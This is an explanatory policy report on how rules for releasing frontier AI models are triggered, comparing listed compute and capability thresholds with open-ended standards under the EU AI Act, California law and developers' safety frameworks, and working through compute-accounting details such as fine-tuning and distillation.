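# Listed Thresholds and Open-Ended Clauses in Rules for Releasing Frontier AI

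## What a release rule is and what makes it apply

A release rule sets out when, and on what terms, the developer of an AI model may let other people use it. This report covers rules for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Such a model can do many unrelated things, from writing software to answering questions in virology, so people can't infer its dangers from its intended use as they can with a kettle. Lawmakers also tend not to want to burden every developer. Most release rules therefore apply only when a case meets a condition written in advance, and much of the debate about these rules is over what that condition should be.

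Release rules come from developers, the European Union and the United States. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that state the risks they test for and what they do about them. The EU regulates frontier models through its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025 and have faced fines since 2 August 2026. In the United States, several states, including California, have passed laws, and members of Congress have introduced bills.

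### The parts of a rule

Every release rule has to specify five things, starting with whom it covers. The AI Act covers the "provider", which *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Coverage can also depend on size. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) limits its heavier duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

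A rule's trigger is the condition that a case must meet before the rule's duties apply. An enumerated threshold is a trigger that the rule-maker wrote down in advance as a number, a described capability or a named risk. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A named risk often comes with a harm floor, which is the minimum number of casualties or amount of damage that must be at stake before the rule applies.

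When a release rule's trigger is met, the developer has a duty to act, and some duties are much more burdensome than others. The developer might have to publish a document, or it might have to keep a finished model off the market, which can cost it most of what it spent on training.

Someone, usually the developer, must also decide whether the trigger has been met and whether the developer has done its duty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

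The last element is the consequence of breaking the rule. A developer that departs from a voluntary framework risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers. A legislature can add legal penalties without setting its own thresholds. In California, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its published framework.

The legal texts each use a different word for release. In this report, "release" means making a model available outside its developer, whether to everyone or to selected users, and "internal deployment" means a developer's use of its own model before or without release. California's term is "deploy", which excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A developer that lends a testing laboratory a model it has not otherwise released has therefore released it in this report's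 sense, but has not deployed it under California's definition. The European term is "placing on the market", which means the first supply of a model in the Union. The European Commission interprets this to include some internal deployment, namely use in processes that are essential to a service for third parties or that affect people's rights. It is much less clear whether the term covers a developer that uses a new model only to speed up its own research, and a rule that starts at release may not apply to that use at all.

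### One rule in three wordings

An invented rule shows how the form of the trigger matters. The first line stays the same: *Before releasing a frontier model, its developer must test it and publish the results.* The second line, which sets the trigger, has three versions.

- **Closed list:** *The developer may not release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or that can break into a well-defended computer network unaided.*
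- **List with a catch-all:** *The developer may not release a model that can do either of those things, or that poses another danger of similar gravity.*
- **General duty alone:** *The developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk to the public.*

A closed list is a set of thresholds with no provision for cases outside it. An open-ended clause, such as a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, requires someone to judge whether it applies. A catch-all clause is an open-ended clause added to a list to cover cases the list does not name.

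Suppose testers find that a model is poor at biology and hacking but can run a hundred thousand tailored scams at once, each able to empty a pensioner's account over several weeks. Under the closed list, the developer may release it even if the testers are alarmed. Under the catch-all, someone has to judge whether fraud on that scale is as grave as a biological weapon. The developer will presumably argue that it isn't, but both sides can compare the fraud with the listed items. Under the general duty, they have no listed items to compare it with and must rely on the word "unreasonable".

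The wordings also differ on cases the list names. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and its developer wants to offer it only to forty vetted vaccine laboratories. The closed list and the list with a catch-all both forbid this, because the capability alone is enough to rule out release. Under the general duty, the developer could argue that the risk is reasonable given who the users are, and it might well be right. Moving from a list to a general duty can therefore loosen a rule as well as tighten it.

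### Selecting a model and deciding its release

In the invented rule, any model that meets the condition is withheld. Many real triggers only select models for scrutiny, and someone decides later, on other grounds, whether a selected model may be released.

The AI Act separates these two jobs. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities above a compute threshold, currently 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, notes that training a model of this size requires allocating compute in advance, so providers can often know early.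 The provider may then argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Once a model is selected, its provider must evaluate it, including by attacking it, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The provider does not need the European Commission's permission to release the model, but under *Article 93* the Commission may request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". That provision contains no numerical threshold or list of capabilities. The Act therefore selects models mainly by a compute threshold but leaves decisions about restricting or removing them to the Commission's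 judgement.

Much of the dispute over thresholds confuses the two jobs, even though mistakes have different consequences in each. If a selecting trigger catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and paperwork and may be able to argue that the rule shouldn't apply, whereas a deciding trigger would stop anyone from using the model. The common complaint that training compute is a crude measure of danger is therefore a strong objection to a rule that would ban models above a certain size, but a fairly weak one to a rule that uses size to choose which models to examine. Defenders of thresholds make the opposite mistake when they reply that the number is "only a filter". A filter that misses a dangerous model does real harm, because nobody outside the developer then has a duty to examine it. The reply works only where there is another way to bring the model under review, such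 as the Commission's power to designate.

The distinction was already visible, though not under these names, when American policy researchers began trying to define "frontier AI" for legal purposes. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of workshops in 2023, separated two meanings of the phrase: models at or beyond the cutting edge, and any models above some level of riskiness. They preferred the cutting-edge meaning. That seems right for selecting models, since a regulator can tell that a model is larger or newer than its rivals before anyone knows what it can do. A definition by riskiness assumes that someone has already done the assessment the rule is supposed to bring about. They also thought that rules giving the government visibility into frontier development were ready to write, but that requirements on what a developer must do before deploying a risky system were not, partly because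 good practice was immature and agencies lacked the expertise.

California's legislators tried the heavier kind of rule first. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, their 2024 bill would have required risk assessments and reasonable safeguards before release. The governor vetoed it, and the law that passed a year later relies mostly on disclosure.

### If-then commitments

Company frameworks mostly take the form of if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues define these as protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. In their example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will put in place stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

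The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example of such a commitment. The developer first names a "tripwire" capability, which in this example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer then states two conditions that any model with that capability must meet. Determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from it, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to be able to steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even store the model until it can.

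It is hard to know when a model has reached a threshold. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would be to ask amateurs to build a weapon with the model's help. Developers therefore use easier tests, such as questions in biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that fails them could hardly replace an expert adviser. A pass proves much less, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. So developers usually leave a buffer, acting when the tests suggest that the capability is near instead of waiting for proof that the model has it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did something like this in 2025, applying heightened safeguards to new models because they had received early warnings or could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. In practice, a condition written as "the model can do X" had become "we cannot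 show that the model can't do X", which is more cautious and leaves more to judgement than the threshold's wording suggests.

Part of the form's appeal is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year can sign the same commitment as people who think such capabilities will never arrive, because the sceptics believe it will require little of them beyond the testing.

The consequence of reaching a threshold varies a great deal, however. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulated in February 2026, Meta does not release models that it rates as "High" risk, and Naver, a South Korean developer, does not deploy systems that it rates as high risk. At both companies, the rating determines the outcome. At NVIDIA, the highest risk score leads to a detailed assessment and a vote of approval or refusal by an independent committee, so the score determines only which models go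 to the committee. Two companies can therefore publish lists of dangers that look the same but commit to quite different actions.

An if-then commitment can list only the dangers that somebody has already thought of. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper acknowledges that the risks that turn out to matter most may be ones that nobody has yet thought of. It argues that perfect foresight isn't necessary, because different dangers often call for the same precautions. Strong security for a model's weights, for instance, helps against any misuse that would begin with stealing them. This is a good answer for a model that meets at least one listed condition, because the precautions it then receives will cover some unlisted dangers as well. But if a model is dangerous only in an unlisted way, the commitment requires no precautions, and the model gets them only if the developer chooses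 to go beyond what it promised.

Nobody knows how likely such a model is, but the possibility is worth taking seriously, especially at the frontier. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) warns that the most advanced models may pose novel risks because they push the state of the art. A list based on experience with earlier models is weakest at covering such risks.

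The question is whether rules that apply only under listed conditions can govern systems whose dangers may not be on the list. This question has two parts because triggers serve two purposes. The first is whether anyone with a duty to look would examine a model that is dangerous in an unforeseen way. The second is whether the rule would let someone who found the danger stop the release.

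## Rules and standards: the legal theory

Lawyers debated the choice between lists and general duties long before there were proposals to regulate AI. They use "rule" in a narrow sense, to mean a law whose content is fixed before anyone acts, such as a speed limit. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to judge each case. A closed list of dangerous capabilities is therefore a set of rules, and a duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk is a standard. Writers on regulation often say "principle" where a lawyer would say "standard".

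### What each form costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between rules and standards as largely a matter of cost. To write a rule, lawmakers must study the conduct closely enough to draw a precise line in advance. With a standard, they can leave most of that work to the people who want to obey it and to the officials and judges who later apply it, all of whom must work out what the words mean in a given situation. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to use, so the cheaper form depends largely on how often people will use it.

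Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 per use. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard has cost 10 + 5*n*. These are equal at *n* = 22.5, so the standard is cheaper for up to 22 uses and the rule is cheaper from the 23rd. By this reasoning, speeding is a good subject for a rule because millions of drivers share the cost of choosing the speed limit.

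The comparison changes a great deal if the rule goes out of date. With five uses a year for ten years, a rule that lasts the whole time costs 150, and the standard costs 260. If lawmakers have to rewrite the rule every year at full price, it costs 1,050. It would then need almost 25 uses a year to beat the standard, compared with 22.5 over its whole life if it never had to be rewritten. But if each rewrite cost 20 instead of 100, about seven uses a year would be enough. This is a reason to let an agency set the details of a rule, if the agency can change them more cheaply than a legislature can.

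Lawmakers often don't revise outdated rules. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, observe that such updates are very rare because of their administrative expense and political difficulty. The old rule then stays in force and leads to wrong decisions, though lawmakers avoid the expense of redrafting it.

Kaplow's reasoning seems to support a rule for selecting which frontier models to scrutinize and a standard for deciding what happens to them. The decision whether to release a model seems poorly suited to a rule, because only a few companies build these models, they release a few each year, and the methods for testing them keep changing. A numerical threshold works well for selecting models, because that test is applied much more often. Every developer that trains a large model has to find out whether the law covers it, preferably before spending the money.

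Kaplow also distinguished when the law gets its content from how detailed it is. A speed limit that varied with the weather, the traffic and the weight of the vehicle would still be a rule, since drivers could look it up beforehand. People who call rules crude are often comparing a short rule with a standard that takes everything into account. A longer rule might do nearly as well, but only if the drafters can foresee the complications.

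The invented figures leave out the harm from wrong decisions, which with frontier AI could be far larger than any cost of drafting or enforcement. Whether rules or standards produce more wrong decisions is a separate question.

### Why a rule misfits its purpose

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) uses a restaurant sign that reads "No dogs allowed" to show how a rule departs from its purpose. Presumably the owner wants the diners to eat undisturbed. The rule is over-inclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, which would not disturb them, and under-inclusive because it does not exclude a bear, which would. Any generalization that stands in for a purpose is liable to both faults. Even one that seems to fit perfectly may fail in a situation that its writers did not imagine.

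The owner could avoid both mistakes by admitting the guide dog and turning away the bear. On Schauer's account, however, an owner who always does this is treating the sign as a rule of thumb, because the sign is a rule only to the extent that people follow it even where it defeats its own purpose. Better drafting can reduce the mismatch between a rule and its purpose, but lawmakers who want the benefits of a rule have to accept some wrong results. The same applies to a developer's own commitments. If a company finds that its model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework, and then asks whether the threshold's purpose applies to this model, it has stopped treating the threshold as a rule, even if it is right about the model.

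Schauer noticed that officials need more authority to extend a rule to a case it misses than to exempt a case it wrongly covers. A waiter who lets in a guide dog despite a "no dogs" sign gives up a power that the sign gave him, whereas a waiter who throws out a pig claims a power that it did not. Similarly, exempting a harmless AI model from a rule is easier to justify than stopping a model that no listed condition covers. The developer of the unlisted model could argue that the legislature, by listing biology and hacking, must have meant to leave out everything else. Schauer added that this difference rests on a view about whether officials' mistakes are worse when they act or when they fail to act. Someone who expects an unlisted danger to kill thousands of people will not think it presumptuous for officials to stop a model that the list does not cover.

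Lawmakers can settle part of this in advance by allowing officials to correct the rule in either direction, as the EU's AI Act does for its compute threshold.

The form of a law also determines who has power. Schauer compared a police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour with one whose orders are to "ensure safe driving". The first decides only how fast the car was going, while the second decides what counts as safe driving. Similarly, the people who write a closed list decide which dangers matter, and they may have done so before the model existed. Under a general duty, whoever interprets the duty makes that decision, and the developer is usually the first to interpret it.

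Parchomovsky and Stein place a list with a catch-all clause between a rule and a standard, and call it a catalog. When a court applies the catch-all, it may ask only whether the new case resembles the listed ones. Their example, based on a Michigan statute, is a ban on leaving a dog, a cat or another pet unattended in a parked vehicle. A court can't excuse someone who left a dog, however good the reason. It can extend the ban to a hamster if it finds that people ordinarily keep hamsters as pets. It can't extend the ban to an alligator, even one adopted as a pet and even if the ban's whole purpose is to prevent cruelty to animals, because an alligator is too unlike a cat or a dog.

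Parchomovsky and Stein argue that a list of examples with a clause covering similar cases gives people more certainty than a standard and takes less work to draft than a complete set of rules. That seems plausible for ordinary crimes, but it is less reassuring for frontier AI, where an unforeseen danger may well not resemble anything on the list. A drafter can reduce the problem by choosing what kind of resemblance counts. "Another danger of similar gravity" covers more than "another weapon of a similar kind", but gives the court less to compare.

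### Regulation by principle

Some regulators have relied on principles for years. British financial services law, for example, expects firms to show that they have built their business around treating customers fairly, which covers more than any list of forbidden sales tactics could. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the legal scholar Julia Black on this example.

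An arrangement like this depends on trust between the firm and its regulator. The firm must trust officials not to punish an honest interpretation because it turned out badly, and officials must trust the firm to tell them what it knows. A firm that loses this trust will ask for written guidance on every doubtful point, which will gradually become a rulebook, while officials who lose it will start requiring particular practices. Trust is hard to rely on in frontier AI because one reason for regulating is the suspicion that developers will cut corners.

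Schuett and colleagues nonetheless recommend starting with principles. They define a rule as a requirement that prescribes or prohibits a specific behaviour, such as an obligation to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. A principle, such as a duty to make frontier systems "safe and secure", lets developers decide how to comply, and the regulator checks case by case whether their behaviour is consistent with the duty. Rules and principles are the ends of a spectrum, and lawmakers must choose a point on it for each requirement. The right point can change over time.

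To find that point, Schuett and colleagues look for the most detail a requirement should contain. Greater detail makes sense when experts understand the risk, ideally including the chain of events that leads to harm, and when it is clear what behaviour would reduce it. Detail is also more valuable where firms particularly need legal certainty. Lawmakers can leave firms more freedom if the firms' incentives match the public interest. Otherwise, lawmakers should either prescribe the behaviour or supervise the firms closely.

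The detail could come from the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical specifications, such as the International Organization for Standardization. Schuett and colleagues would give the job to whoever has the expertise and the information, can make changes fast enough, and has incentives close to the public's. A higher body should also be able to supervise the one it delegates to. A specification-writing committee full of industry representatives might be a bad choice despite its expertise, because its incentives could differ from the public's.

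Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023. One was the safety framework with capability thresholds. Under a specific law, lawmakers would set the thresholds and prescribe the tests. The researchers thought the law should instead require each developer to have a framework and describe its purpose and main parts. They argued that thresholds were too new, good practice in testing for dangerous capabilities did not exist, and experts disagreed about which safeguards matched which capabilities. They also favored abstract requirements for most of the other practices, but thought lawmakers could already specify the categories of information that developers must report about their models.

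Under this arrangement, the list of dangers is in the developer's framework instead of the statute, and the regulator judges whether the developer has written a good list. The developer is also responsible for dangers it did not list, because its underlying duty is to keep risk acceptable, not merely to follow the list.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that, in the early years, lawmakers require developers to follow high-level principles, regulators and independent third parties closely watch how they do it, and governments urgently build up regulators' expertise. Regulators would have powers to investigate, and might require a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) before each deployment. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. All this would apply only to companies building frontier systems. The requirements would probably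 become more specific as good practice emerged and regulators learned to recognize it.

### Whether the regulator can do its part

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues state openly:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
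- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The assumptions about poorly understood risks and new practices still looked sound in early 2026, given the inconclusive tests that Bengio and colleagues reported. However, these assumptions aren't enough on their own to justify principles. Schuett and colleagues accept that specific rules can reduce a poorly understood risk, but expect such rules to be less effective or more burdensome than necessary. A good deal of unnecessary burden may be worth accepting to prevent a pandemic, though probably not to prevent a rise in spam.

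Developers have researchers and unrestricted access to their own models, and a law that prescribes one safeguard gives them little reason to invent a better one. But the freedom to choose their own safeguards also lets them look for the cheapest practice that will satisfy an inspector. Schuett and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether bad incentives favor rules or principles. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle honestly might also obey the letter of a rule and exploit its gaps, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Their criteria call for either a specific rule or considerable oversight when incentives diverge, and since they mostly decline to recommend specific rules, their proposal depends on effective oversight.

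The weakest part of the proposal is its plan to rely most on principles at the beginning, when regulators know least. By the proposal's own comparison, compliance with a principle is harder to verify and enforcement costs more, so regulators would need the most skill before they have had time to acquire it.

Schuett and colleagues answer that assessing a safety practice is much easier than specifying one, that regulators already have or will soon have some of the necessary expertise, and that they can call on outside experts for the rest. This is partly right. An official who reads several developers' safety cases can ask why one company ran a test that the others skipped, even if the official could not have designed the test. But it is harder to notice what every company has left out. A safety case is likely to be weak on an unforeseen danger because nobody has thought of the right test,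 and the official will rely mostly on evidence that the developer chose to collect.

The choice between a rule and a standard also depends on how often each misses a dangerous model. Suppose we add to the earlier figures a harm of 1,000 for each miss. If the rule misses one case in 100, the average harm is 10 per use, which raises the rule's total cost per use to 11. If a capable regulator applying the standard misses only one case in 200, the standard costs 5 to apply and 5 in harm, or 10 in total. The rule then costs more both to write and to use, so the standard is better regardless of the number of uses. If a weak regulator applies the same standard and misses one case in 50, the standard costs 25 per use, and the rule becomes the better choice from the seventh use. Nobody knows the real error rates, but in this example the regulator's skill determines which is better, even though the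 wording of the law stays the same.

The evidence on real regulators is not encouraging. Toner and Fist doubt that agencies have enough expertise, and Bengio and colleagues reported that developers' judgements lack a check. Under a weak regulator, a principle mostly leaves developers to regulate themselves, and the public may wrongly think somebody is checking. A crude rule would at least give an inexperienced official something to enforce, such as a requirement that the developer run a named test. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if one or more of their assumptions turns out to be wrong.

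American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed requirements towards principles. Regulators could write detailed requirements at the start because the military had developed the technology and they knew more about it than the industry did. The requirements were burdensome and did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and from the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that AI regulators don't start with this advantage in knowledge. This is only one industry's history, but it suggests that whether rules or principles come first depends on who knows more at the outset. It also shows that even expert regulators can write detailed rules that fail to prevent a serious accident.

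The later step, from principles to rules, will not happen by itself either. Developers may prefer to keep their freedom, and a busy regulator can keep postponing the work. When requirements become specific, they are likely to resemble what the largest companies already do, since that is the practice available to copy. A statute could set a date by which the regulator must either publish specific requirements or explain why it can't. The deadline would make the regulator consider the question, though it would not ensure that the requirements are good.

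Legal uncertainty affects developers unevenly, although the largest can surely afford the lawyers to deal with it. Schuett and colleagues note that principles can lead firms to do too much or too little, depending on their appetite for risk. A cautious company will read "acceptable risk" strictly and a reckless one will read it generously, so until the regulator steps in, the principle mainly restrains the cautious company, which needs it less.

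### The case for rules

A rule gives a developer notice of the condition before training begins, so it can plan for it or decide not to build the model. Under a standard, the developer may find out only after paying for training whether it can release the model, and Parchomovsky and Stein warn that such unpredictability can deter desirable conduct as well as harmful conduct. The developer may also complain that the law was too vague to obey. Later decisions help less than one might hope, because a ruling on one case often gives little guidance on the next. Schauer thought that people frequently overstate the arguments from certainty and predictability. There is some reason to agree with him in frontier AI, because a threshold such as "can meaningfully help a novice" looks like a rule but leaves a developer unsure whether its own test results meet it.

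Equal treatment may be the stronger argument for rules. Two developers whose models meet the same condition have the same duty, whatever officials think of them. Principles let a regulator treat companies differently according to their record. This is sensible when the record is a good guide to behaviour, but it becomes dangerous if officials start judging the record by political loyalty. Rules are also easier to enforce, because an official only has to establish that the condition was met. A drawback is that developers who want to stay just outside the law know exactly where to stop.

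Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues for rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes how, in June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of one developer's models and asked another to hold back a release, which amounted to licensing without a licensing law. ARI also claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety commitments over the past two years. It concludes that government must set mandatory standards and that penalties must not depend on "political whims". It considers principles a necessary start but says they seldom make useful legislative text.

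ARI's minimum conditions for a federal law include "a rules-based approach to controlling AI deployment", meaning a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases. The procedure would apply where a developer violates clear standards or a model poses "substantial risks to public safety". The public safety criterion is as open-ended as anything Schuett and colleagues propose, because someone would still have to decide which risks are substantial.

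Schauer's distinction between two kinds of rule explains why this is consistent. Some rules determine the outcome, as a speed limit does, while others establish who may decide, which cases they may hear and how they must proceed, but leave the outcome to their judgement. ARI wants the second, procedural kind for stopping a deployment, even where the danger is left undefined. A developer can't use such a rule to determine in advance whether its model is too dangerous to release, but the rule can prevent an official from inventing the procedure after deciding on the result, which is the main risk of an open-ended power.

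ARI's proposal would still need a capable regulator. It calls for independent checks that developers meet the standards, and the government would supply these at first because no private market for them exists yet. A legislature can write a fair procedure fairly quickly, but finding people who can judge the evidence will take longer. A closed list would require the same expertise if the listed capabilities are hard to measure.

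## Compute thresholds

Training compute is probably the easiest trigger to check. The developer adds up the arithmetic operations used to train the model and compares the total with a number in the law, so nobody has to decide what counts as meaningfully helping a novice.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A language model learns from text divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The usual estimate is therefore:

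training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would presume that the model carried systemic risk. Training on 13 per cent more text probably wouldn't make the model noticeably more dangerous, but any sharp boundary will separate some cases that are nearly the same.

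The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large language models of a common design. They also give a hardware-based method, in which the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. One image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. If the chips averaged half their peak speed, the total was about 10^23 FLOP.

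Both methods are approximate. The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. This margin is wider than the gap between the two models above.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers use both and take the geometric mean (the square root of the product). If the hardware method gave a figure 1.4 times higher for the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the geometric mean would be about 1.07 × 10^25, which would move the model from below the threshold to above it. Erben and colleagues think such errors are tolerable because compute thresholds are usually set a factor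 of ten apart. That seems fair for a threshold that only selects models for scrutiny, but less so for one that bans them, because a small estimation error could then get a model banned.

### What goes into the total

Developers first pre-train a model on a huge general dataset, which usually takes most of the compute. They then fine-tune it on smaller, carefully chosen datasets, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks it attempts. The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, and the European Commission tells providers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They can leave out safety tests and failed experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something. If the developer trains the model further after release, that compute adds to the same total, so a released model can still cross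 the threshold.

A provider that trains on synthetic data, meaning data generated by another model, must count the compute used to generate it if the data is not public. This includes compute spent on discarded samples, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The provider does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

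These rules matter most for distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then generates a trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text requires only the prediction step, at about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which takes another 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold, although its teacher's training compute was twelve times the threshold. If the developer had generated ten trillion tokens and kept only the best tenth, the compute used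 to generate the discarded text would also have counted, putting the student over the threshold.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the teacher model's computing, since counting it would bring in every small model that learned from a large one, however harmless. But leaving it out means the total can greatly understate the computing behind a model's abilities.

Experts also disagree about whether to count compute used after pre-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that regulators should count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent and developers would find it very burdensome to recalculate the total for every version. Heim also contributed to the Joint Research Centre study a year later, which recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the final model's parameters. By then DeepSeek,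 a Chinese developer, had spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages. If the model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training divided its compute in the same way, its total would be about 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would exceed the EU threshold under the 2025 method but not the 2024 one.

AlphaGo Zero, an older system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move during training, but only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. A count that covered only the learning step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the training compute. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play, because the moves were useful mainly for training that system.

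### Models that somebody else has modified

Many developers let outsiders download a model's weights and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an outsider becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes what the model can do or the risk it poses. As an indicative criterion, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

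The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large at present. It set the threshold high so that the many companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes would not become regulated developers. But a small amount of well-chosen training can change a model considerably. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data. Its score on a standard test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 per cent, and the extra training used about 2 per cent of the original compute. Training that produced a similar improvement in a more dangerous subject would fall well below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the fraction is only indicative, but it would first have to learn of the modification.

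### The thresholds and what they are for

The EU has two compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about the amount needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset, normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must then meet basic duties on documentation and copyright. Above 10^25 FLOP, extra duties on systemic risk apply. Providers can rebut either classification. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

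A provider that contests the systemic-risk classification must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't base its case on its safeguards, because a model with good safeguards still poses risks that need continued management. As the model ages, the provider can more easily argue that it falls short of the most advanced models, because the Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard. The compute threshold, however, doesn't update automatically.

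The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. While it was in force, developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people attacked the model. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. California adopted 10^26 in Senate Bill 53 to define a frontier model, and New York did the same in its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws are mainly about disclosure.

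The thresholds differed by a factor of ten partly because they were meant to cover different models. Heim and Koessler observed that in July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so the executive order's threshold served as early warning of models that did not exist yet. The EU's threshold already covered a few of the best models then available, probably including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. A regulator could use the lower threshold to check developers' claims about current models. The higher threshold would leave fewer models to check but might miss some dangerous ones.

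A third purpose, halting the development of more powerful AI, requires a much lower threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants such a halt, has drafted an international agreement. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI argues that the threshold should be conservative because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. But exceeding 10^24 FLOP would be enough to prohibit a training run, so people who accept a compute threshold for choosing which models to test have no particular reason to accept this one.

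### Heim and Koessler's argument

Heim and Koessler's first premise is that training compute correlates with risk, though only loosely. Scaling laws describe a fairly regular relationship between training compute and how well a model predicts text. Better prediction tends to bring greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. Each of these three links is imperfect. As a made-up example, if the correlation at each step were 0.8, and each step depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Such imperfect links are why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, though they defend its use.

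The second premise is that developers know the compute figure early, because they have to plan for the chips. The European Commission expects them to estimate it before pre-training starts. By contrast, they can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

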